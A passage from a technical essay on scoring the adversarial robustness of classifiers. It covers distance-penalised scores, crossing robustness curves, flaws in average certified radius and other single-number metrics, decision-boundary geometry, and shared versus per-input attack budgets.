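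The scores also can't swap order more often than the robustness curves cross, because one classifier's lead in area shrinks only while the other has the lower robust error. If the curves cross exactly once, the scores swap order when the classifier that is less robust at small budgets has the larger mean distance, and otherwise keep the same order.

Dominance holds for the logarithmic penalty as well as the linear one, but it can fail for the quadratic. For example, A dominates a third classifier that has half its inputs at distance 0.5 and half at 1.45. With a break-even distance of 2, A's linear score is 0.50 and the third classifier's is 0.51. A quadratic penalty with the same break-even distance reverses the order, giving A 0.75 and the third classifier about 0.71. The quadratic penalty is small at short distances, so A's advantage there counts for less.

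Even for linear classifiers, dominance can also depend on the norm. Risse and colleagues give an example of two whose curves cross under L2 but not under L∞, because changing the norm stretches the two curves by different factors.

Requiring dominance can leave many classifiers unranked. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) compares ordinary performance across datasets, not robustness, but in its experiment the stricter, curve-by-curve version of dominance ranked only two pairs of classifiers and identified no overall best or worst.

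### Recovering the curve from the scores

A single score throws away most of the robustness curve, but the scores at all values of λ together contain the whole of it. Since I(t) = t·V(1/t), and R is the slope of I, differentiating gives

R(1/λ) = V(λ) − λV′(λ).

On a graph of V against λ, the formula gives the height at which the tangent at λ meets the vertical axis. For B with λ between 1/3 and 5, V is 0.5 − 0.1λ and its slope is −0.1, so the formula gives 0.5, which is correct because half of B's inputs fail at any budget from 0.2 up to 3. V has a corner at the budgets where the curve jumps, and there we have to take the slope on the side of smaller λ.

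Two scores are enough to calculate the average robust error over part of the curve. Multiplying each score by its break-even distance gives two areas. The difference between the areas, divided by the difference between the distances, is the average robust error between those distances. B's scores of 0.42 and 0.45 have break-even distances of 1.25 and 2, so the areas are 0.525 and 0.9. Dividing the difference of 0.375 by 0.75 gives an average robust error of 0.5.

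### Do real classifiers change places?

Risse and colleagues tested this in 2020 on publicly available models with a small architecture. On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard model with four models trained for robustness. One used adversarial training (training on attacked images), and another minimised a robust loss, which is a bound on the worst case. The other two widened the margins around training points, one combined with adversarial training and one for several norms at once. The table gives the robust error they measured under L∞.

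| Training method | Budget of 1/255 | Budget of 4/255 | Budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Robust loss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Margins and adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Margins for several norms | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training ranks first of the four robust methods at a budget of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range that researchers normally use for this dataset. The full curves cross several times under both L∞ and L2.

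The ranking under a penalised score would depend on λ. With linear interpolation between the reported points, the average robust error from 1/255 to 8/255 is 0.59 for the robust loss and 0.68 for adversarial training. If the break-even distance is 8/255, budgets below 1/255 make up only an eighth of the range, too little to give adversarial training the better score.

Risse and colleagues also proved that there is no limit to how often two error curves can cross. For any two finite, disjoint sets of budgets, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers with perfect clean accuracy such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget in one set and the second at every budget in the other. The construction needs only points on a line. One classifier's boundary is near the points of one class, the other's is near the points of the other class, and the distances alternate so that the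 error curves cross repeatedly. Someone who reports only a few budgets can therefore, in principle, choose them to make either classifier look better.

This gives more weight to their count of 22 papers, of which 12 reported a single budget and five reported a handful. Only five looked extensively at different budgets, and three of those studied randomized smoothing, which produces a guaranteed distance for each input anyway.

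Some papers seem to have moved to testing at many budgets, but the leaderboards have not. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses nine L∞ budgets for two-class problems and twelve for problems with more classes, and Rajhans and Khawarey use ten. RobustBench still ranks models at one budget per norm. When Scionis and colleagues recomputed rankings at ten budgets in July 2026, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under L∞. Some of these moves probably mean little, because nearly every model fails at very large budgets and tiny differences decide the order. Under L∞, they observed only one pair of models changing places beyond the standard budget.

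One of their L2 examples looks like a milder version of A and B. At the standard budget of 0.5, a model from Wang and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 70.3%, against 58.9% for one that Maini and colleagues trained against three norms at once. The order reverses only at larger budgets, so the Wang model has the better penalised score at any λ of 2 or more. But the Maini model's mean distance is about 1.5% larger, so it must have the better score when λ is small enough.

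### The trouble with ranking by the mean

Ranking classifiers by mean distance gives the same order as using a very small λ, so using the mean is still a choice of λ. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) found in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that this choice had affected a whole line of research.

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common label. If a share p of the copies get that label, the prediction can't change within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This distance, called the certified radius, is a lower bound on ρ for a correctly classified input. Researchers average the radius over the test set, counting misclassified inputs as zero.

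With σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input increases its radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising p from 0 to 0.76 on a hard input increases its radius from 0 to 0.7, so both improvements add the same amount to the mean radius. With a break-even distance of 1, only the second changes the penalised score, because the easy input was already worth nothing to the attacker, while the value of the hard one falls from 1 to 0.3.

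Sun and colleagues also compare a classifier that has p = 0.9 on every input with one that always predicts the same class, on a dataset split evenly between two classes. With the usual 100,000 noisy copies, the constant classifier has a radius of about 3.8 on half the inputs and zero on the rest. Its mean radius is therefore 1.9, compared with about 1.28 for the first classifier. If we treat the radii as the true distances, the first classifier has the better penalised score when the break-even distance is below about 2.6.

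Researchers developing these methods were, in effect, using a very small λ. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them customised the model and claimed the best results so far, but seven of those ten based the claim on average radius and did not improve accuracy at every radius. On CIFAR-10, the methods with higher averages were less accurate on hard images than plain training with noise. To show that a method can raise the average by neglecting hard images, Sun and colleagues dropped those images from training, concentrated on the easy ones, and got the highest average radius yet on that dataset.

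### Thresholds, reciprocals and ratios

Other single numbers combine success and distance without a penalty. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* uses the area under the accuracy curve up to the budget where accuracy falls below a chosen minimum. The reasoning is that nobody will use a classifier below that minimum, so it doesn't matter how far below it is. With a minimum of 50%, A gets 1 and B gets 1.6. With a minimum of 75%, A still gets 1 but B gets 0.2. The minimum accuracy has to be chosen in place of λ, and the ranking depends on it just as much.

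In the paper's experiments on CIFAR images, with the minimum accuracy set at 70%, a model trained against L2 perturbations of 0.5 did better by this measure than models trained against larger perturbations. The other models gained accuracy at budgets where they were already below the minimum, but lost accuracy at smaller budgets.

We could also score each input by the reciprocal of its distance. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) calls 1/(ρ + 10⁻⁸) the attackability of an input and averages it over the dataset. The average is 1 for A and 2.67 for B, so A is more robust by this measure. Nearly all of B's average comes from the inputs at 0.2. Moving them to 0.001 would raise the average to about 500, but an attacker with λ = 0.5 would gain very little, because B's penalised score would rise only from 0.45 to just under 0.5. If we count ρ as zero for clean errors, as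 before, one error in a thousand inputs adds 100,000 to the average.

The reciprocal 1/ρ(x) is the value of the penalty coefficient λ at which x stops being worth attacking. Averaging these reciprocals, however, gives enormous weight to inputs that every realistic attacker would already attack.

Very large distances can also be misleading. Sridhar studied models that first predict 312 attributes of a bird, such as the shape of its beak, and then use them to predict the species. A new training method raised the average change in attributes needed to cause an error from 0.46 to over 4,200, and attackability fell from 3.8 to 0.0005. But each predicted attribute is between 0 and 1, so two sets of attributes can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. An input whose nearest error is 4,200 away therefore has no possible evasion in attribute space, and its penalised value would be zero, the same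 as if the nearest error were 18 away.

A ratio rewards the attacker for success gained per unit of distance. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) uses one to train an attack that adds noise to small patches of an image. The reward at each step is the shift in the model's probabilities away from the true label, divided by the added L2 distance. This is a sensible way to choose the next patch because the attack continues until the label changes.

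A ratio is harder to interpret as a measure of a classifier. If the attacker must attack every input, total success divided by total distance is 1 for A and 0.625 for B, so B is more robust. If the attacker can choose which inputs to attack, the best ratio for B is 5, reached by attacking only the inputs at distance 0.2, so A is more robust. The best ratio always depends only on the nearest input.

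A ratio can also favour attacks that achieve very little. When success is graded, a shift of 0.01 at a distance of 0.001 has a ratio of 10, twice that of a complete success at a distance of 0.2. With λ = 0.5, the penalised values are about 0.01 and 0.9 respectively.

### AURORA's distance adjustment

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) reduces the credit for distant attacks by multiplying instead of subtracting. Its tool, AURORA, tests classifiers on tables of data, where an attack designed for images may produce records that could never exist. AURORA sets a threshold T equal to twice the number of categorical features plus the sum of the absolute medians of the numerical features. Changing a category counts as a distance of 2, so changing every category is roughly within the threshold. Invalid values add to the distance.

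If x is the amount by which the distance exceeds T, AURORA multiplies the attack's success rate by

- 1, if x = 0
- 1 − 0.9x/T, if x is between 0 and T
- T / (20(x − T/2)), if x is more than T.

An attack gets full credit up to a distance of T and a tenth of that credit at 2T. Beyond 2T the credit keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so an attack earns some credit at any distance.

Silva and colleagues tried AURORA on a network-intrusion classifier with 99.74% accuracy. The attacks in this table were meant to get 737 records of malicious traffic classified as benign. A2PM is designed to preserve the structure of such data, while HopSkipJump comes from image research.

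| Attack | Distance | T | Success rate | Adjusted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | 2.04 | 4.02 | 84.53% | 84.53% |
| HopSkipJump, output corrected to valid values | 4.0 | 4.03 | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| HopSkipJump, original | 145.6 | 4.02 | 100% | 0.14% |

The adjustment correctly discounts an attack that succeeds by producing impossible records. But an adjusted rate of 0.14% is little evidence of how robust the classifier is, because the attack was not designed to keep evasions close to the original records. A penalised score assumes that the attacker considers distance when choosing an evasion, and A2PM shows that much closer evasions existed.

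AURORA's overall robustness score is 100 minus the average of three percentages: the adjusted success rate, the adjusted rate of changed predictions and the relative loss of accuracy. Using the most effective attack for each measure gives the classifier a score of 13 out of 100 against the attacks suited to tabular data and 73 against the original image attacks. Silva and colleagues present the 73 as a warning that a user could mistake a fragile model for a robust one. Almost all of the 27 points lost against the image attacks come from the 81.07% relative loss of accuracy, which AURORA doesn't adjust for distance.

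The ranking of classifiers A and B depends on the threshold. If we apply the multiplier to each input separately, a threshold of 1 gives A an adjusted success rate of 1 and B a rate of about 0.52, so B is more robust. A threshold of 0.5 gives A a rate of 0.1 and B a rate of about 0.51, so A is more robust.

In their results, Silva and colleagues apply a single multiplier to each attack, based on the median distance. This can make the measure very unstable. Suppose the threshold is 1, and 51% of B's inputs are at a distance of 0.2 and 49% at 3. The median is 0.2 and the adjusted success rate is 1. If the shares are swapped, the median is 3 and the adjusted rate drops to 0.03. The penalised score at λ = 0.5 would only fall from 0.459 to 0.441.

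## What the score sees of the decision boundary

The best attack moves an input only as far as the nearest error, and is worthwhile only if that error lies within the break-even distance, 1/λ. The penalised score therefore depends only on the classifier's clean errors and on the correctly classified inputs within 1/λ of its decision boundary.

The size of the region behind the boundary doesn't affect the score. Suppose the toy spam filter let through only messages up to 0.01 past the line and marked everything beyond that as spam. Messages B, C and D would be just as easy to get past the filter, and at λ = 0.5 their values would still be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

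The score also doesn't measure how many directions lead to an error. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around 100 CIFAR-10 images for the nearest point on the boundary, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly, so each image had many directions in which the boundary was only a little farther away than its nearest point. A classifier with the same shortest distances but only one short direction per image would get the same score.

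### Estimating the score from the data along the boundary

When λ is large, the strip is thin, and the score depends mainly on how much data lies right beside the boundary. Let P be the density of correctly classified data next to the boundary, added up along its whole length and on both sides. A small budget ε lets the attacker flip everything within ε of the boundary, so

R(ε) ≈ R(0) + Pε.

The penalised score is the average of R(ε) over budgets from 0 to 1/λ, and the average budget in that range is 1/(2λ). Therefore

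V(λ) ≈ R(0) + P/(2λ).

The strip holds a share P/λ of the data, and each input in it is worth half a success on average.

For example, let the data be uniform on the interval from −2 to 2, with a density of 1/4. Inputs below 0 belong to one class and inputs above 0 to the other, and the classifier's threshold is exactly 0. The classifier labels all the data on both sides correctly, so P = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. At λ = 4, the strip reaches 0.25 in each direction and the score is 0.5/8 = 0.0625. This is also the exact value, because the density is constant across the strip.

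Here P is twice the density of the data at the boundary, because each class stops abruptly at 0. If the classes overlap and their densities vary smoothly, only one class is correct on each side, and the two correct densities add up to the density of the data there.

The approximation treats the strip as flat, so it needs a smooth boundary that bends little over a distance of 1/λ. García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, use the standard correction for curvature. Moving a small patch of the boundary a distance ε perpendicular to itself multiplies its area by a factor 1 ± κε for each direction in which the surface can bend, where κ is the curvature in that direction. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so there are 3,071 such factors. If the boundary were a sphere of radius 1, a surface 0.01 further out would have about 19 trillion times the area.

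Real boundaries are less extreme. At every boundary point Paiton and colleagues examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, so the factors partly cancel. They also found that adversarial training flattens the boundary and moves it further from the images. The approximation should therefore work better for adversarially trained networks, though these measurements don't show how large λ would have to be.

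The formula also assumes Euclidean distance. Under another norm, a budget of ε covers a strip of a different width, and the width depends on which way the boundary faces. For the toy filter, an L∞ budget of 1 covers inputs up to a Euclidean distance of 1.4 from the boundary, and an L1 budget of 1 covers inputs up to 0.8 from it, so P must be multiplied by 1.4 or 0.8 respectively. In 3,072 dimensions, the L∞ factor can range from 1 to about 55.

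P describes the distribution the data comes from. A finite test set has no density, and its score is exactly R(0) once λ is large enough.

### A mislabelled island

Suppose the classifier on the interval from −2 to 2 mislabels inputs between 0.9995 and 1.0005, an island of width 0.001 around 1. The clean error rises from zero to 0.00025, which few test sets would reveal. But the island has two edges, each with correctly classified data on its outer side, so P rises from 1/2 to 1. At λ = 4 the score roughly doubles, from 0.0625 to 0.12525.

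A classifier can make the same number of errors without adding any boundary, for instance by putting its threshold at 0.001 instead of 0.

| Classifier | Clean error | P | R(0) + P/(2λ) | Exact score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Threshold at 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.25 | 0.0315 | 0.0625 |
| Threshold at 0, with the island | 0.00025 | 1 | 0.12525 | 0.12525 |

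Moving the threshold changes the score by less than a millionth, while the island adds more than 0.06.

The approximation fails badly for the moved threshold. The classifier is wrong just to the left of 0.001, so P includes only the data on the right. P omits the correctly classified data that starts again 0.001 further left, well inside the strip of width 0.25. The approximation would be accurate here only if the break-even distance were below 0.001. For the approximation to be accurate, both the boundary and the density of correctly classified data must change little across the strip.

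An island of width w in data of density q adds qw to the clean error, and its two edges add a penalty of q/λ. The edge penalty is larger than the added error whenever the island is narrower than the break-even distance, 1/λ. For an island of width 0.001, the edge penalty is 250 times the added error at λ = 4 and equal to it at λ = 1,000.

If we shrink the island to a single point, the clean error disappears but the score stays at 0.125. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) point out in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* that two classifiers can differ only on a set of size zero and still have different robust error. To avoid this, they define a version that takes the lowest value among all such classifiers, which would remove the single point but not an island of width 0.001.

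Because the score penalises extra decision boundary, it can rank a less accurate classifier above a more accurate one. Suppose the inputs between 0.9995 and 1.0005 really do belong to the other class. A classifier that labels them correctly has no clean error but scores about 0.125, because the attacker can move nearby inputs into that interval. A classifier that ignores the interval is wrong on 0.025% of inputs but gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.06275.

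### Adversarial risk as a penalty on boundary length

Bungert and colleagues prove that the robust error always splits into ordinary error and a charge for boundary. For every budget ε above zero,

R(ε) = R(0) + ε·Per(ε),

where Per(ε) is the share of inputs that are correctly classified and within ε of the boundary, divided by ε. They call it a nonlocal perimeter. The equation is exact, and it holds for any two-class classifier, any distance that is a metric, and any data distribution, including a finite sample. Averaging it over budgets gives an exact formula for the penalised score at every λ:

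V(λ) = R(0) + λ ∫ ε·Per(ε) dε, with the integral running from 0 to 1/λ.

If Per(ε) is a constant P, this reduces to R(0) + P/(2λ).

The equation only separates the errors that existed before the attack from the ones the attack creates. More importantly, Per(ε) behaves like a perimeter. For any two regions, the perimeters of their union and their overlap never add up to more than the perimeters of the original two. Bungert and colleagues use this property, under some technical conditions, to prove that a classifier with the lowest possible robust error exists. With Euclidean distance, at least one such classifier has a boundary without corners, even if the classifier with the lowest ordinary error has a jagged one.

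Per(ε) counts data, so it isn't a length in the everyday sense. It is zero for any boundary that stays at least ε from all the data, however long that boundary is.

The results that involve actual length are for small ε. García Trillos and Murray start from the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible ordinary error, and follow its boundary as ε grows from zero. In one dimension, the boundary is a set of thresholds. At each threshold of the best classifier, the two classes must have equal densities at distance ε from the threshold, each measured on its own side. Otherwise a small shift of the threshold would reduce the robust error.

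They prove that this condition is enough for small budgets. The class densities must have continuous derivatives and cross at finitely many points, with different slopes at each crossing. Then, for every budget up to some ε₀ > 0, the thresholds traced from the Bayes classifier give the lowest robust error of any classifier. The theorem doesn't give the size of ε₀.

In one of their examples, two equally common classes are normally distributed, the first with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the second with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The Bayes classifier assigns inputs between about −2.57 and 1.24 to the first class. Solving their condition for a budget of 0.1 moves these thresholds out to −2.83 and 1.31. A boundary in one dimension has no length to reduce, but both thresholds have moved to where data is sparser.

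In higher dimensions they prove less. Their theorem covers only Euclidean distance, and it assumes that the equation for the moving boundary has a smooth solution, which they suspected but did not prove. They also compare the robust problem with an explicit penalty on length, namely minimising

R(0) + ε × (boundary length, weighted by the density of the data).

In a formal calculation, the boundary starts to move in the same direction and at the same speed in both problems as ε rises from zero. The two problems therefore agree to first order at the Bayes classifier, but their solutions may differ at larger budgets.

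Data with uniform density can show the effect of boundary length alone. If the data are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1 and the probability of the second class equals the distance from the centre, the Bayes boundary is a circle of radius 0.5. The circle with the lowest robust error at a budget of 0.05 has a radius of about 0.437. Because the density is the same everywhere, the circle shrinks only to shorten the boundary. Minimising the penalised score with a break-even distance of 0.05 gives a radius of about 0.472. The circle shrinks less in this case because the score also averages over all smaller budgets.

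Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, prove that the nonlocal perimeter converges to a density-weighted length as ε goes to zero, in a sense designed for minimisation problems. Their result allows the class densities to jump, as in the example with the threshold at 0. When the densities jump, a tiny shift of the boundary can halve the perimeter, as in the table above, and the limit uses the smaller value.

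This result matters most when several classifiers tie for the lowest ordinary error. If the boundary also meets a smoothness condition, the most robust classifiers approach the tied classifier with the smallest weighted boundary as the adversarial budget shrinks. For example, if two classes are equally common throughout some interval, every threshold there gives the same ordinary error, but under a small adversarial budget the most robust threshold is where the data is thinnest.

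Morris and Murray (2024) proved in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* that, when the Bayes classifier is unique, the robust classifier's whole boundary converges to the Bayes boundary as ε goes to zero, so no stray piece can remain far away. Their bound on the distance is proportional to ε^(1/(d + 2)), where d is the number of dimensions. For a budget of 0.01 and the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, this factor is 0.9985, so the bound is almost the same as it would be for a budget of 1.

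*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) replaced this with a bound proportional to ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. The theorem covers any norm, with a suitable definition of smoothness for each. It requires one class to become clearly more likely than the other as we move away from the boundary.

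A rough calculation explains the square root. In two dimensions, rounding off a corner to a depth r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, for a gain of about εr. It also mislabels an area of about r², where the correct class is more likely than the wrong one by about r, so the extra error is about r³. The gain and the extra error balance when r is about √ε.

Morris and colleagues extend their bounds to finite training sets, but the number of examples must grow roughly as ε to the power −Cd, where d is the number of dimensions and C is between 1.5 and 3. With C = 2 and a budget ε of 0.01, two-dimensional data would require about 100 million examples, and the number needed for images is unattainable. They also study the best classifier with a boundary of any shape, whereas a real network can produce only some shapes and training may not find the best of them. For image classifiers,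 the theorems explain why adversarial training should smooth the boundary, but they don't predict where it will end up.

### When success is graded

Many evaluations measure success on a continuous scale, such as the probability that the classifier gives to a wrong label. If s(x′) is the success at x′, the attacker's value at x becomes

max over x′ of ( s(x′) − λ·d(x, x′) ).

Suppose success can rise by at most L for each unit of distance. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of s. A move of length d then gains at most Ld and costs λd, so

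s(x′) − λd ≤ s(x) + (L − λ)d.

If λ is at least L, the right-hand side never exceeds s(x), so moving an input never raises success by more than the distance penalty. The score is then the average success on unaltered inputs and contains no information about what an attack could achieve. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) likewise uses a Lipschitz property to bound a worst-case loss.

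If λ is below L, some moves may increase success by more than the distance penalty, and the attacker may go past the boundary because success keeps rising there. If success is either 0 or 1, it jumps at the boundary, so there is no finite threshold L, and an input close enough to the boundary is worth attacking at any λ.

The logistic function is the usual way to turn a classifier's output into a probability. Let u be the distance past the boundary, with negative values on the correct side, and let

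s = 1 / (1 + e^(−ku)).

The slope k controls how quickly the classifier becomes confident on either side. The curve is steepest at the boundary, where success rises at a rate of k/4, so L = k/4. If λ is smaller than this, an attacker who moves continues until the rate falls to λ. Success at that point is

s* = (1 + √(1 − 4λ/k)) / 2,

which is always more than a half. Before moving, the attacker compares the net value of reaching s* with the value of staying put.

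### Rescaling confidence

Changing k changes a classifier's confidence without changing any of its labels. Engineers routinely do this with temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's outputs by a constant so that its probabilities match how often it is right. The decision boundary and every minimum adversarial distance stay the same, but the penalised score changes. The table shows this for the toy spam filter on its five messages, with λ = 0.5.

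| Slope k | L | Where the attack stops | Value of message C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | no move pays | 0.310 | 0.321 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.44 past the boundary | 0.233 | 0.337 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.11 past the boundary | 0.533 | 0.520 |
| 0-or-1 success | none | at the boundary | 0.600 | 0.560 |

The score falls from 0.520 to 0.321 when we reduce k from 40 to 1, although the sender needs the same changes to get each message through. Message C's value both rises and falls over this range. At k = 1, the filter's confidence on C is so low that the sender gets 0.310 without changing the message. At k = 4, the filter's confidence on the original message is high, and the sender has to move the message well past the boundary before the filter gives the wrong answer with high confidence.

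Rescaling can also reverse a comparison. A second filter that misses message A by as much as the first, but has its boundary only half as far from each of the other messages, is less robust. With 0-or-1 success, its score is higher, at 0.68 compared with 0.56. But if the second filter has k = 1 and the first has k = 40, their graded scores are 0.371 and 0.520, so the second appears more robust.

A scaling factor used during training, rather than after it, changes the boundary the network learns, so a change in the network's score may reflect a real change in robustness. *LipSSD* (2026), a study of object detectors with a limited Lipschitz constant, uses such a factor in the training loss to trade accuracy against robustness, with larger values favouring accuracy. *LiST* (2026) compares scaling during training with scaling afterwards. Networks trained with different Lipschitz constants had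 calibration curves similar to those of a single network rescaled after training, but the network with a constant of 1 was much less accurate than the one with a constant of 32, so similar confidence doesn't imply a similar boundary.

One way to put confidence on a common scale is to build networks whose output can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. The size of the output is then a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2021) trains such networks with a loss whose ideal solution changes at a rate of exactly 1 almost everywhere. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the output near the data was close to the actual distance to the boundary.

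If we pass such an output through a logistic function with scaling factor τ, L is at most τ/4, so no move gains more than its distance penalty when λ is above τ/4. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) observes that tuning τ in the training loss is equivalent to tuning the network's Lipschitz constant, so even these networks can be compared only at the same τ. Serrurier and colleagues note that computing an ordinary network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, so in practice we can only bound the threshold.

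The threshold also depends on the measure of success and the shape of the penalty. If success is the logarithmic loss, log(1 + e^(ku)), it keeps rising past the boundary at a rate that approaches k. With a linear penalty and no limit on the inputs, the score is the ordinary loss when λ is at least k and infinite when λ is smaller. With a squared-distance penalty, as in the training method of Sinha and colleagues, a short enough move increases success by more than the penalty wherever success has a nonzero slope.

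Calibrating both classifiers on the same data removes arbitrary differences in scale, but a graded score still mixes confidence with distance. For comparing only how far an attacker has to move an input to change its label, 0-or-1 success is safer because rescaling can't affect it.

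## Hard budgets, shared budgets and penalties

A spammer who has paid for ten hours of rewriting can divide that time among messages in any way, and can use most of it on a few messages if that gets more of them through. We can model this as a shared budget, b, which limits the average distance over all inputs, counting an unmoved input as zero. The best attack under a shared budget is also a best attack under a distance penalty, for the right value of λ.

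### Spending a shared budget

Every evasion counts equally, so the attacker should start with the inputs nearest the boundary and work outwards until the budget runs out. Under the toy filter, the five spam messages, A to E, are at distances 0, 0.2, 0.8, 1.4 and 18. A shared budget of 0.4 per message gives the sender a total of 2. Message A requires no change, and B and C together use 1. The remaining 1 is too little for D, but the sender can attack D with probability 1/1.4, or 0.714. If each message stands for a large batch of similar ones, this means rewriting 71% of D's batch. The success rate is then 3.714/5, or 0.743.

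To prove that no attack does better, let vᵢ be the probability of attacking input i, which is at distance ρᵢ. Moving an input past its nearest error wastes budget, so the success rate is the average of vᵢ and the amount spent is the average of vᵢρᵢ. For any λ of zero or more,

average of vᵢ ≤ average of vᵢ + λ(b − average of vᵢρᵢ)
= λb + average of vᵢ(1 − λρᵢ)
≤ λb + V(λ).

The first step holds because the attacker can't exceed the budget, so the bracketed term is never negative. The last step holds because vᵢ(1 − λρᵢ) is at most max(0, 1 − λρᵢ). Every λ therefore gives an upper limit on the success of every attack within the budget.

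One λ makes the limit exact. Suppose the budget runs out on an input at distance ρ*, and set λ = 1/ρ*. The attacker has spent everything, so the first step is an equality. Inputs nearer than ρ* have v = 1 and inputs further away have v = 0, which are the choices that achieve the maximum in V(λ). At ρ* itself, 1 − λρ is zero and any probability will do. The greatest success rate is therefore

S(b) = min over λ of ( λb + V(λ) ).

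For the five messages, ρ* is 1.4 and λ is 0.714. The two terms, 0.286 and 0.457, add up to 0.743 as before. If the budget covers every input that can be flipped, the minimum is at λ = 0.

Blanchet and Murthy proved the formula for general distributions. Ho-Nguyen and Wright point out that on finite data this is the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with divisible goods.

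### The coefficient as a price

Economists would call this λ a shadow price, meaning the extra success from one more unit of budget. While the sender is partway through D's batch, each extra unit of average distance adds 1/1.4, or 0.714, to the success rate.

Knowing the penalty λ also lets the attacker decide about each input separately. With only a shared budget, the sender can't decide whether to rewrite D without knowing how far away the other messages are. Given λ, they can rewrite every message whose distance is below 1/λ. This rule leaves only the inputs at exactly 1/λ undecided, and in Blanchet and Murthy's solution the attacker changes those with whatever probability uses up the remaining budget.

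The conversion also works in reverse, since V(λ) is the maximum of S(b) − λb over b. A classifier that scores at least as well as another at every λ also does at least as well at every shared budget.

When the order of the classifiers depends on λ, fixing b differs from fixing λ. For example, suppose classifier A has every input at distance 1, and classifier B has half at 0.2 and half at 3.

| Budget | What it limits | Share of A flipped | Share of B flipped |
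|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | each input's distance | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | the average distance | 50% | 63% |
| 1 | each input's distance | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | the average distance | 100% | 80% |

With a shared budget of 0.5, the attacker can flip half of A's inputs. Flipping the nearer half of B's inputs uses only 0.1, and the remaining 0.4 flips a further 0.4/3, or 13%. A is more robust at shared budgets below 0.7, and B is more robust between 0.7 and 1.6, at which point the attacker can flip every input. At 0.7 the shadow price is 1 for A and 1/3 for B, so comparing A and B at one shared budget means comparing them at two different values of λ.

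### What a hard budget leaves unspent

Under a hard budget, any allowance left over from one input can't be used on another. If the sender may move each of the five messages by up to 0.4, only A and B get through, for a success rate of 0.4 instead of 0.743. A needs none of its allowance and B needs half, while C, D and E would each have to move more than 0.4 to reach the boundary.

An attacker with a shared budget can copy any attack that a hard budget of the same size allows, so the shared budget is at least as dangerous. Bai, He and colleagues give the same intuition in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*. The attacker makes smaller changes to images close to the decision boundary and uses the remaining budget to make larger changes to the others.

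The gap can be very large at small budgets. If correctly classified data with density P lie right beside the boundary, V(λ) is roughly R(0) + P/(2λ). Minimising λb + P/(2λ) gives λ = √(P/(2b)), and so

S(b) ≈ R(0) + √(2Pb),

whereas a hard budget ε gives about R(0) + Pε. For the uniform data on the interval from −2 to 2, with the threshold at 0, P is 1/2. A hard budget of 0.01 flips 0.5% of the inputs, and a shared budget of 0.01 flips 10%. The attacker gets the 10% by moving every input within 0.2 of the threshold and leaving the rest alone.

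Most papers on this subject describe the two budgets with Wasserstein distances, which measure how far apart two distributions are. If the data before and after the attack are pictured as two heaps of sand, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance the grains must travel to turn one heap into the other. The Wasserstein-infinity distance is the smallest possible value for the longest distance any grain travels. A shared budget allows any altered dataset within a Wasserstein-1 distance of b. A hard budget allows any within a Wasserstein-infinity distance of ε, as Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) also note in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*. Neither budget allows the labels to change.

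Wasserstein-2 lies between them. It limits the root-mean-square distance, so long moves use up disproportionately more of the budget. At a limit of 0.5, the attacker can flip 25% of A and 53% of B.

Research on guarantees has mostly used hard budgets. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2022) instead guarantees a model's accuracy when the whole data distribution shifts by a limited Wasserstein distance. Its method applies random transformations to the input before classifying it.

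### The best classifier under a shared budget

On a finite dataset, a small enough shared budget b can move only part of the probability mass of the correctly classified input nearest the decision boundary. If that input is at distance η from the boundary, the attack's success rate is R(0) + b/η. Ho-Nguyen and Wright conclude that the best classifier under such a budget has the fewest possible clean errors and, among classifiers that tie, the largest η. A small hard budget gives less incentive for a large margin, because increasing the margin beyond ε doesn't lower the success rate further.

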